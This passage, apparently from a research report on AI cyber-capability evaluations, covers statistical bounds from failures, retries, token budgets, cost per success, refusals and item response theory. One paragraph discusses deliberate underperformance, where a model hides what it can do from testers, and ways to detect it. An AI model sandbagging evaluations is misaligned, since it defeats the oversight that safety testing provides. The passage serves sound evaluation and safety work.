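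Predicting difficulty may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. One software task in Krsteski and Meyer's data looked average from its description, yet agents succeeded only 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's instructions left out necessary information. Such an omission alone can put a task at the top of a difficulty ladder, and a model's failure on that task is then not evidence of inability. Zhang and colleagues guarded against impossible tasks by including a working solution for every task in Cybench.

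### Thin at the top

Even a correctly ordered set may have too few hard tasks. UK AISI had few human timings for the six longest tasks in its May 2026 set, and none of the six is longer than 12 hours. In the 2024 test of o1, AISI had two expert-level tasks and none at nation-state level. It described nation-state-level tasks as inherently difficult to build. With so few hard tasks, a single one that is unusually easy or hard for models can change the conclusion.

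A small group of hard tasks may also test a narrow set of skills. Of the 11 Cybench tasks with first solve times over two hours, six are cryptography and none is in the category for exploiting flaws in compiled programs. A model that failed all 11 might still be very good at exploiting such flaws.

The other fault is a large gap between the last task a model solves and the first one it fails. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results the gap was fairly small, since the hardest solved tasks took the fastest human teams 11 minutes and the next one took 20. The gap is much larger at the top of Cybench, where the second-hardest task took the fastest team 7 hours and 34 minutes and the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. If a model solved only the easier of these two, its limit could be anywhere between them.

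Testers can fill a gap by making easier versions of the task the model failed. Irregular notes that a task's difficulty changes if the solver gets a hint or the source code, or if the target program lacks some of its usual protections. In the running example, a tester could give the model one version of task 6 that identifies the flaw and another that only hints at where to look. If the model solves the first and fails the second, it probably failed task 6 because it couldn't find the flaw. If it fails both, at least part of its difficulty is with the steps after finding the flaw.

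## How much zero successes can rule out

Suppose the six tasks in the running example are in the right order, task 6 is a fair stand-in for the harm, and the model has failed task 6 in all ten attempts. The model might still be able to succeed often enough to matter and have been unlucky ten times, a possibility that arithmetic can assess. Or something in the test may have held the model back, in which case the arithmetic would reflect the test more than the model's ability.

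### Bounds from a run of failures

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of failing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 50%, it would fail ten in a row about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence against 50%. With p = 10%, it would do so 35% of the time, so ten failures are very weak evidence against 10%.

The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce the observed failures less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper bound. It solves the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

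p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

From about 30 attempts upwards, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer.

The bound shows only what the ten failures can rule out by themselves, which is not much. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the model's success rate on task 6 is below 26%, because that probability would also depend on what one believed before the test. For example, the model solved task 5 only once in ten attempts, so a rate of 26% on a harder task looks unlikely, and 2% or 3% looks quite plausible.

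Public tests tend to use few attempts per task, which puts them near the top of the table. In its harder capture-the-flag tests, AISI averaged five attempts per model, and a task with no successes in five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 45%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts at Zero Energy, the range that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Twelve failures there would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%.

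A tester can get a lower figure by pooling tasks. Ten hard tasks with five failures each make 50 failures, which puts the upper bound on the average success rate at about 6%. But a low average doesn't rule out a high success rate on one task. If the model had a 45% chance on one of the ten tasks and no chance on the others, its average would be 4.5%, which is within the bound. An attacker who could choose among the ten tasks would look for that one.

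### Retries

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A tester would need 59 failures in a row to exclude a 5% success rate with 95% confidence.

At the upper bound given by the same formula, the chance of n failures is 5% by definition, so the chance of at least one success in n further attempts is 95%. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that at least one of the next ten attempts succeeds. To show that an attacker with ten tries has at most a 10% chance of success, the tester needs 285 failures.

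Developers often report the effect of retries as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the tester made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For task 5, with one success in ten, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. For task 6, pass@k is zero for every k up to 10, and the formula has no answer for larger values. A report that gives "pass@10 = 0" is repeating the original zero and has added no information about an attacker's eleventh try.

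Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that OpenAI estimated pass@12 from 16 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and that Anthropic reported pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that fails all 16 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 17%, and one that fails all 30 could still have a rate of up to about 10%.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be, because every attempt in a test usually shares the same instructions and tools. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with some wordings of the instructions and never with others, and the two kinds of wording are equally common. Its average success rate is 25%. If attempts were independent at that rate, ten straight failures would happen only 6% of the time. But a tester who picks one wording and uses it ten times will see ten failures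 about half the time. An attacker who does the same will succeed at least once about half the time, rather than the 94% the retry formula predicts.

Correlation between attempts makes a run of failures less reassuring and retries less useful to an attacker. These effects don't cancel out, because the attacker can change the wording after a failure, which the tester may never have thought to do. On tasks from a hacking competition for high school students, Wei and colleagues found that having a model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt worked better than simply repeating the attempt.

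Many retries can greatly raise a model's success rate and still leave many problems unsolved. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model software problems to fix. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every problem had carried a 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The chances must have varied a great deal between problems, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into the retry formula overstates the gain from retries. METR (2026) cites a more extreme case, the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

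There is a similar, second-hand figure for hacking. According to dyb's *The escape had a price tag*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, when spending was capped at $2 per flaw. It scored 66.7% with thirty trials, at about $45 per task.

The number of retries an attacker gets depends on the target. Wei and colleagues contrast an attacker who studies a copy of a program, and can restart as often as he likes, with one who faces a live login page that locks accounts after repeated failures. The second attacker may get only one chance, although he could practise on a replica first. An attacker who doesn't care which victim he hits can spread his attempts over thousands of them. A safety claim therefore has to include the number of attempts it covers.

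### When the attempt ends too early

The upper bound applies to the success rate under the test's conditions. If every attempt stopped before the model could have finished, even 299 failures would show only that the model can't do the task in the time it had.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment run with Irregular. Each organisation tested leading models released by the end of November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns, both far more than testers normally allow. Both also let the models condense the history of a long attempt to fit within the amount of text they can process at once.

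In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. It gains a little over five points with each of the four to five doublings, and the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were never solved at 10 million tokens but were solved at least once at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

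AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, the 299 attempts needed for a 1% bound on a single task would cost about $3,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a failed attempt tends to use its whole budget, but it would stay under $18,000. That is expensive for one task in a large test suite, but a very small expense for a company deciding whether a model needs costly safeguards.

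AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Later work has supported the direction of the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the number of tokens that models needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour-long task, and it would need billions for a week-long one. No model that AISI tested completed the 20-hour range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

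A fixed cap on a model's budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On a difficulty ladder, a model can fail the hardest tasks because of the cap, even if it would have finished every task with a larger budget.

The token budget has a large effect on published estimates of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. AISI estimates that for the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research, a safety research group, found a similar jump in its *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. Its main result, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, is a horizon at 50% success of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that the horizon rose to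 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Rerunning the same tasks with 2 million tokens would have separated the two effects.

### Has the curve levelled off?

Testers can't keep raising the token budget forever, so they need a way to tell when more tokens have stopped helping. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use the gain from the last doubling of the budget. They subtract the success rate at half the token cap from the rate at the full cap, then divide by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat the curve as flat if that gain is under one percentage point. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its curve is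 still rising.

By this measure, all ten models AISI had run on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds even at a budget most testers would consider generous. On The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A plateau like this supports an inability argument much better than a low score at a small budget does.

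Extra tokens don't help much on every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum token budget, and scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, hacking is among the tasks where limiting tokens to save money would most understate what a model can do.

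A task that the model never solves has a success rate of 0% at both 25 million and 50 million tokens, so its curve is flat and passes the test. But the curve would have been just as flat right before the first success. The measure is therefore useful only for the hardest tasks that the model does solve, or for a quantity that can rise even when an attempt fails, such as the number of steps completed on The Last Ones.

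Testers with a budget of 50 million tokens can run twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each or one of 50 million. Twenty failures put an upper bound of 14% on the success rate, but only for short attempts. One failure on a long attempt gives an upper bound of 95%. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into several attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model works step by step in a computer environment. Hacking tasks are of the second kind, although the comparison didn't include them. For the hardest hacking tasks, long attempts are probably the better use of tokens until making them longer stops helping much, and repeated attempts are better after that.

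Telling the model its budget may matter too. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a week approaches a problem differently from one who expects to work for a day. It isn't clear how large this effect is for models.

### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't show whether an attacker could afford the failures. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of its cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, so each success cost about $224. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, the success rate was 4.16% and the cost per success was $965. Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved, which seems right for a criminal who can try repeatedly.

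Cost per success can't be calculated when there are no successes. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 is quite different from one abandoned after $2. The upper bound on the success rate can be used to make this comparison more precise. After ten failures at $10 each, that bound is 26%, so the expected cost per success is at least $39. In general, a run of failures at a steady price per attempt rules out an expected cost per success below about a third of the total spent. That minimum is about $3,300 for the $10,000 test and about 70 cents for the $2 test.

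AISI and Irregular also use cost per success to decide how long an attempt should run. At a very small budget, nearly every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest setting the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

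Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at a task, at $0.20 per million tokens. Five succeed, after 9, 13, 15, 18 and 40 million tokens, and the other fifteen reach the limit of 50 million. The tester can then work out what would have happened under lower limits.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 0 | $20 | none to divide by |
| 10 million | 1 | $40 | $40 |
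| 20 million | 4 | $75 | $19 |
| 50 million | 5 | $169 | $34 |

The dip is at 20 million tokens. That is a sensible cap for an attacker who wants to use few tokens per success, but it is less suitable for a tester who wants to show that a model can't do something. It would have missed the fifth success. Because longer tasks need more tokens, using the same cap on a harder task might produce zero successes even if the model could succeed with more tokens. The dip on the hardest solved task is therefore better treated as a minimum cap when testing for inability.

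*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) makes this kind of calculation with real data from Cybench. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 86.4% of the time with up to $2.10 per attempt. If the same attempts had been capped at $0.80, the success rate would have been 76.1%.

Irregular notes that cost per success matters less when a skilled group is attacking one particular live system, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders and close off the route. The chance of success in the first few tries then matters more. Prices also fall, and a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so a report will stay useful for longer if it gives token counts as well as dollars.

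### Other reasons for a zero

A model may fail because its tools are poor. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people used the leading chatbots of August 2025 to attempt capture-the-flag tasks. Both novices and technically skilled users found the harder tasks very difficult, even with eight hours to work on them. People without hacking expertise can now solve all of these tasks with AI agents. The models have also improved, so the agents don't explain all of the change. Holding the model fixed and changing the set-up around it would isolate the effect of the tools. Reading the failed attempts also helps. Wei and colleagues saw agents get stuck repeating the same command, and some scaffolds couldn't trim the history when it outgrew the model's context, but an attacker might fix both faults in an afternoon.

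The task may be broken. Before their experiments, Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks in InterCode CTF, a public benchmark, because they were unsolvable. Evaluators can check for this by running a known solution in the same environment, with the tools the model had. A range like Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route, may have no known solution to run. Until some model solves such a range, repeated failures could mean that it is impossible.

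Individual attempts can also break. EconoTimes reports that an infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, after eleven successes. AISI gave the result for completed runs only. Counting the broken run as a failure would have changed the result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12. On a task the model rarely solves, the same mistake could produce a zero.

Refusals are easier to detect if someone checks for them. Kassianik and colleagues gave every model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, without running a single command. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%. Since 9.4% of 117 is 11, Sol appears to have succeeded on every attempt it didn't refuse, though it may have been more willing to try the easier tasks. Two smaller models from the same family,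 Luna and Terra, refused less often and scored 79.5% and 65.8%. Ranking the family's models by these scores would put them in nearly the reverse order of their ability.

Kassianik and colleagues identified refusals by searching the models' replies for typical phrases of apology or inability and by recording when the provider's filter was triggered. They say Fable's zero is not evidence that it lacks the ability. A tester should count refusals separately and then repeat the test with the safeguards off, because a developer can remove refusals. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security teams. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the model is built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be better at some hacking skills and to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing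 it responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for Sol.

The hardest cause to rule out is deliberate underperformance, where a model could do the task but doesn't try, or has learned in training to hide what it can do. This would show up as odd failures on easy tasks if done clumsily, but if done carefully it would look like an ordinary failure at the limit of the model's ability. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed as a key assumption that training had not given the model a reason to mislead the testers. The support for this came from OpenAI, which asserted, among other things, that the relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed. That assurance is useful, but it depends on the developer knowing what its training has done. Clymer and colleagues ask for a more direct check, which is to train the model on human demonstrations. An ability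 the model was withholding would probably surface quickly, while one it lacked should take longer to learn.

### What further training can draw out

Training also matters when nobody suspects the model of holding back, because an attacker with its weights can train it further. Wei and colleagues tested what a small budget could achieve with an openly available coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They allowed eight hours of computing on a single high-end processor, worth less than $36. The model got no help from people or stronger models, only a signal showing whether it had captured the flag. They compared several ways to use the budget, including more attempts, longer attempts, rewritten instructions, and training on the model's own successes.

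The best of these raised the success rate from a baseline of 58% by more than 40% in relative terms. Rewriting the instructions gave the largest gain per dollar. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful attempts also improved its performance on tasks it hadn't seen. After longer training, the model succeeded more often on the first try at the practice tasks, but it succeeded less often when it had many tries because its attempts had become more alike.

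These results don't show that cheap training can turn a zero into a success, because the tasks came from a high school competition and the model could already do more than half of them. A model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes, and it has never succeeded on task 6. But a serious attacker could spend thousands of times more than $36 and add outside expertise. For a model with public weights, a zero before any further training is weak evidence about what people will eventually do with it. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the developer can make a narrower claim, as long as it says so and keeps the weights secure.

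### What a report must state

A reader can treat a zero as evidence of inability only if the report gives enough detail to exclude the other explanations. For each task with no successes, it should state:

- how many attempts the testers made, how many they threw out and why, and the upper bound that the remaining failures give;
- how many tries the attacker in the safety claim would have, and the chance of success that the bound still allows over that many tries;
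- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, how many failed attempts ran into one of them, and the total spent;
- whether success was still rising with budget on the hardest tasks the model did solve;
- which version of the model the testers used, with which tools and instructions, and what happened when they changed these;
- how they know that the task was solvable in the environment the model had;
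- how many attempts ended in a refusal, and whether the safeguards were on;
- what grounds there are for believing that the model was trying, and which of those grounds are the developer's word;
- whether anyone trained the model further for the task, how much they spent on it, and whether an attacker could do the same.

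## Estimating ability with item response theory

Ten failures at task 6, taken alone, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Item response theory (IRT) also uses the AI model's other results, such as its six successes on task 3 and its single success on task 5. IRT is a family of statistical models, originally developed for human exams, that place test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. Results on some tasks can then be used to estimate the chance of success on others, including tasks the test-taker has never solved.

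### One number for ability, one for difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It rises to 73% on a task one unit easier and 95% on a task three units easier, and falls to 27% and 5% on tasks one and three units harder. The curve approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches either, so in this theory every AI model has some chance of succeeding at any task. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the probabilities.

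A tester fits the Rasch model by finding the values of θ and b that make the observed results most probable. Usually the tester has results from many AI models on many tasks and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. For the running example, suppose that the six tasks' difficulties have already been estimated from tests of other AI models as −3, −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that only one ability is unknown. The best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, 29 out of 60. The expected number is 27.7 at an ability of 0 and 31.5 at an ability of 0.5, and it reaches 29 at an ability of about 0.17.

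| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Actual successes in 10 attempts | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected successes at ability 0.17 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The ability estimate has a standard error of 0.36, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.54 to 0.88. The fitted success rate on task 6 is 5.6%, with a range of roughly 3% to 11%.

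### Why success on easier tasks matters

At a success rate of 5.6%, ten failures in a row would happen 56% of the time, so the score of zero on task 6 is about what the Rasch model predicts. An attacker with 20 independent tries would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that a weaker model attempts the same tasks and scores 8, 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. It also scores zero on task 6, so its success rate there has the same upper bound of 26%. But its fitted ability is about −2.0, which implies a success rate of only 0.6% on that task. If the assumptions of the Rasch model hold, the stronger model's estimated success rate on task 6 is nearly nine times as high because it had partial success on tasks 3, 4 and 5.

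The attempts at task 6 contribute very little to this estimate. If the tester deleted all ten failures and fitted only the other five tasks, the predicted success rate on task 6 would be 6.0% instead of 5.6%. Nearly all of the prediction comes from the easier tasks and from the assumption that the same curve connects them to task 6. If task 6 is a barrier because it requires an ability the AI model lacks, the true rate is zero, but the Rasch model would still give 5.6%. The Rasch model cannot represent a barrier because it assumes that the success rate falls gradually as tasks get harder.

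### Tasks that separate models sharply

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When a task has high discrimination, AI models with ability slightly below its difficulty nearly always fail, and those slightly above it nearly always succeed. When discrimination is low, the success rate rises slowly with ability. The Rasch model is the special case in which discrimination, a, is 1 for every task.

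Discrimination strongly affects predictions for tasks whose difficulty is far from a model's ability. If the ability in the running example stays at 0.17 and task 6 has a discrimination of 2, the predicted success rate falls from 5.6% to about 0.4%. With a discrimination of 0.5, it rises to about 20%. A model with that success rate would still fail ten times in a row 11% of the time, so ten failures don't rule out a rate that high.

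In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 192 AI models on eight benchmarks of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. They first estimated each test item's discrimination and difficulty, averaging over an assumed bell-shaped distribution of abilities. They then held those values fixed and estimated each AI model's ability. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold across the items within each benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

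That counts against the Rasch model, but the extra parameter, discrimination, is hard to estimate. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, and far fewer AI models exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. They kept 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones. A tester with results from a dozen AI models is unlikely to be able to measure the discrimination of a single hard task. It would be more honest to report the predicted success rate for several plausible values of discrimination.

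### How much each attempt tells

An attempt that is nearly certain to succeed or fail teaches a tester little about ability. IRT measures this with the information that one attempt gives:

information = a²P(1 − P)

When a is 1, an attempt at a task whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.25 units of information. If the task is three units harder, the probability of success, P, is 4.7% and the information falls to 0.045. The tester would need five or six attempts at the harder task to learn as much about ability as from one attempt at the matched task.

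The information from separate attempts adds up, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. In the running example, ten attempts at each task give a total of 7.6, which is why the standard error is 0.36. Tasks 3 and 4 supply 60% of that total, and task 6 supplies 7%.

Evaluators can also use the formula to choose which task to run next. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, for 30 agents whose full results they already had. After each result, they updated the agent's estimated ability and picked the most informative remaining task. They started from a prediction based on how the agent's language model and scaffold had done in other combinations. That prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, but after about 40 tasks the choice of method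 made little difference.

A tester can save a lot of money this way, but the procedure avoids the hardest tasks because the fitted curve makes their results so predictable. An inability argument depends on those predictions being right, so the tester still has to run the model on the hardest tasks.

### When everything is solved, or nothing is

If the model in the running example had solved every task on every attempt, no finite ability would fit best. An ability of 5 would make the results quite probable, 10 would make them more probable, and 20 more probable still. If the model had failed every attempt, the estimate would fall without limit in the same way.

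Assuming a prior distribution of abilities makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the model solved all 60 attempts. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the model's estimated ability is about 4.1. With a standard deviation of 3, which Ge and colleagues use in one of their comparisons, it is about 6.1. The predicted success rate on a new task of difficulty 7 would be 5% in the first case and 29% in the second.

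Tasks have the same problem. If no AI model has ever solved task 6, its estimated difficulty rises without limit, so the value of 3 in the running example must have come from something other than the results. With a difficulty of 5, the predicted success rate would be under 1%. Ten failures would then happen 92% of the time, compared with 56% at a difficulty of 3, so the failures aren't enough to tell which value is right. This matters a great deal for the strongest models, whose ceiling failures are often on tasks that no other model has solved either.

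One response is to define difficulty without using test results. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds puzzles in which the solver continues a sequence. He calculates each puzzle's difficulty from the rule that generated it, combining how much information it takes to specify the rule with how much computation it takes to apply it. Across twelve language models, the rank correlation between this difficulty and success was −0.79. The method can produce puzzles of known difficulty before any AI model can solve them. Hacking tasks with planted flaws also start from a known solution, but there is no obvious formula for calculating difficulty from that solution.

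### Human time as the difficulty scale

Time horizons offer another way around the problem, because people can time or estimate a task that no AI model has solved. METR (2026) fits a curve that amounts to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task and h is the length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter equation with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. The slope β plays the part of discrimination, except that it belongs to the AI model rather than to the task. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, from repeated attempts at about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and security.

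If the 50% horizon is h, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours if β is 1, and about one hour if β is 0.6.

A model can succeed at tasks longer than either horizon. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, it would still succeed 9% of the time if β is 1 and 20% of the time if β is 0.6. An 80% horizon is useful for deciding whether to rely on an AI model for work, but an attacker who can easily retry would care more about the task length at which the model succeeds 5% of the time, which could be many times longer.

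The scale also assumes that a task's length determines its difficulty for an AI model, which is only partly true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of those tasks, it would fail all of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. A horizon therefore describes an average over tasks, and the success rate on a particular task near the horizon may be close to zero or 100%.

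The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for the models rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

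### How fast horizons have grown

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR figures showing that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this update put the horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

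The trend is more reliable than the horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with several treatments of uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A safety claim about a particular model depends on its horizon, so the robustness of the trend does little to support it.

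AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the longest horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

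The difference between doubling times of eight months and 4.7 months is large enough to disrupt a safety plan. If a model has a one-hour horizon and the dangerous task takes a person eight hours, the horizon must double three times to match the task. That would take two years at the older rate and 14 months at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

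AISI couldn't place those two models precisely, for the same reason that IRT can't assign an ability to a model that solves every task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its full suite has 96 tasks, but only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap in place. To locate a horizon, a tester needs tasks long enough that the success rate starts to fall, and the suite had none. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

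METR had met the same limit a little earlier. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. A developer can't use an interval that reaches 66 hours to argue that a model can't do a week's work.

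### Predicting results on unseen tasks

One way to test IRT is to fit it to some of the results and see how well it predicts the rest. Ge and colleagues did this with four benchmarks for software agents. They predicted each task's difficulty from a language model's grades of the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needed. Some versions also used a numerical summary of the task's text. They treated each agent's ability as the sum of an ability for its language model and an ability for its scaffold.

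They scored the predictions by how well they separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance. Krsteski and Meyer's warning about this measure applies here, so the comparison with a simple baseline matters more than the score itself. For unseen tasks and benchmarks, the baseline was the average success rate of the agent or its language model. For unseen agents, it was the average success rate on the task. The last column shows the score of an IRT model fitted to all the results.

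| What the predictor had not seen | Benchmark | Baseline | Best prediction | IRT with all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New pairings of known language models and scaffolds | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO (making software faster) | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

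The predictor closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the full IRT model for new pairings, but less than 40% for a new benchmark. An inability argument usually resembles the new-benchmark case, since it extends results from test tasks to a real target that nobody has tested. The method also can't make predictions for a newly trained language model until testers have some results for it.

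The predictions did improve when the grader could see more than the task's description. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions from its grades alone scored 0.786 when it saw only the description and 0.845 when it also saw the code, the tests and a correct solution. A tester building a difficulty ladder normally has a working solution for each task and could show it to the grader.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to AI agents' results on defensive security tasks. They gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 software projects containing security flaws, which the agents had to find and repair without being told what was wrong. The model placed 66 tasks, with an interval of 48 to 78, above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, meaning that its predicted success rate on each was below 50%.

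A task can be above an agent's ability without being impossible for it. Opus never solved 52 of the 250 tasks, but other agents solved 32 of those. None of the eleven agents solved the remaining 20.

### One skill or several

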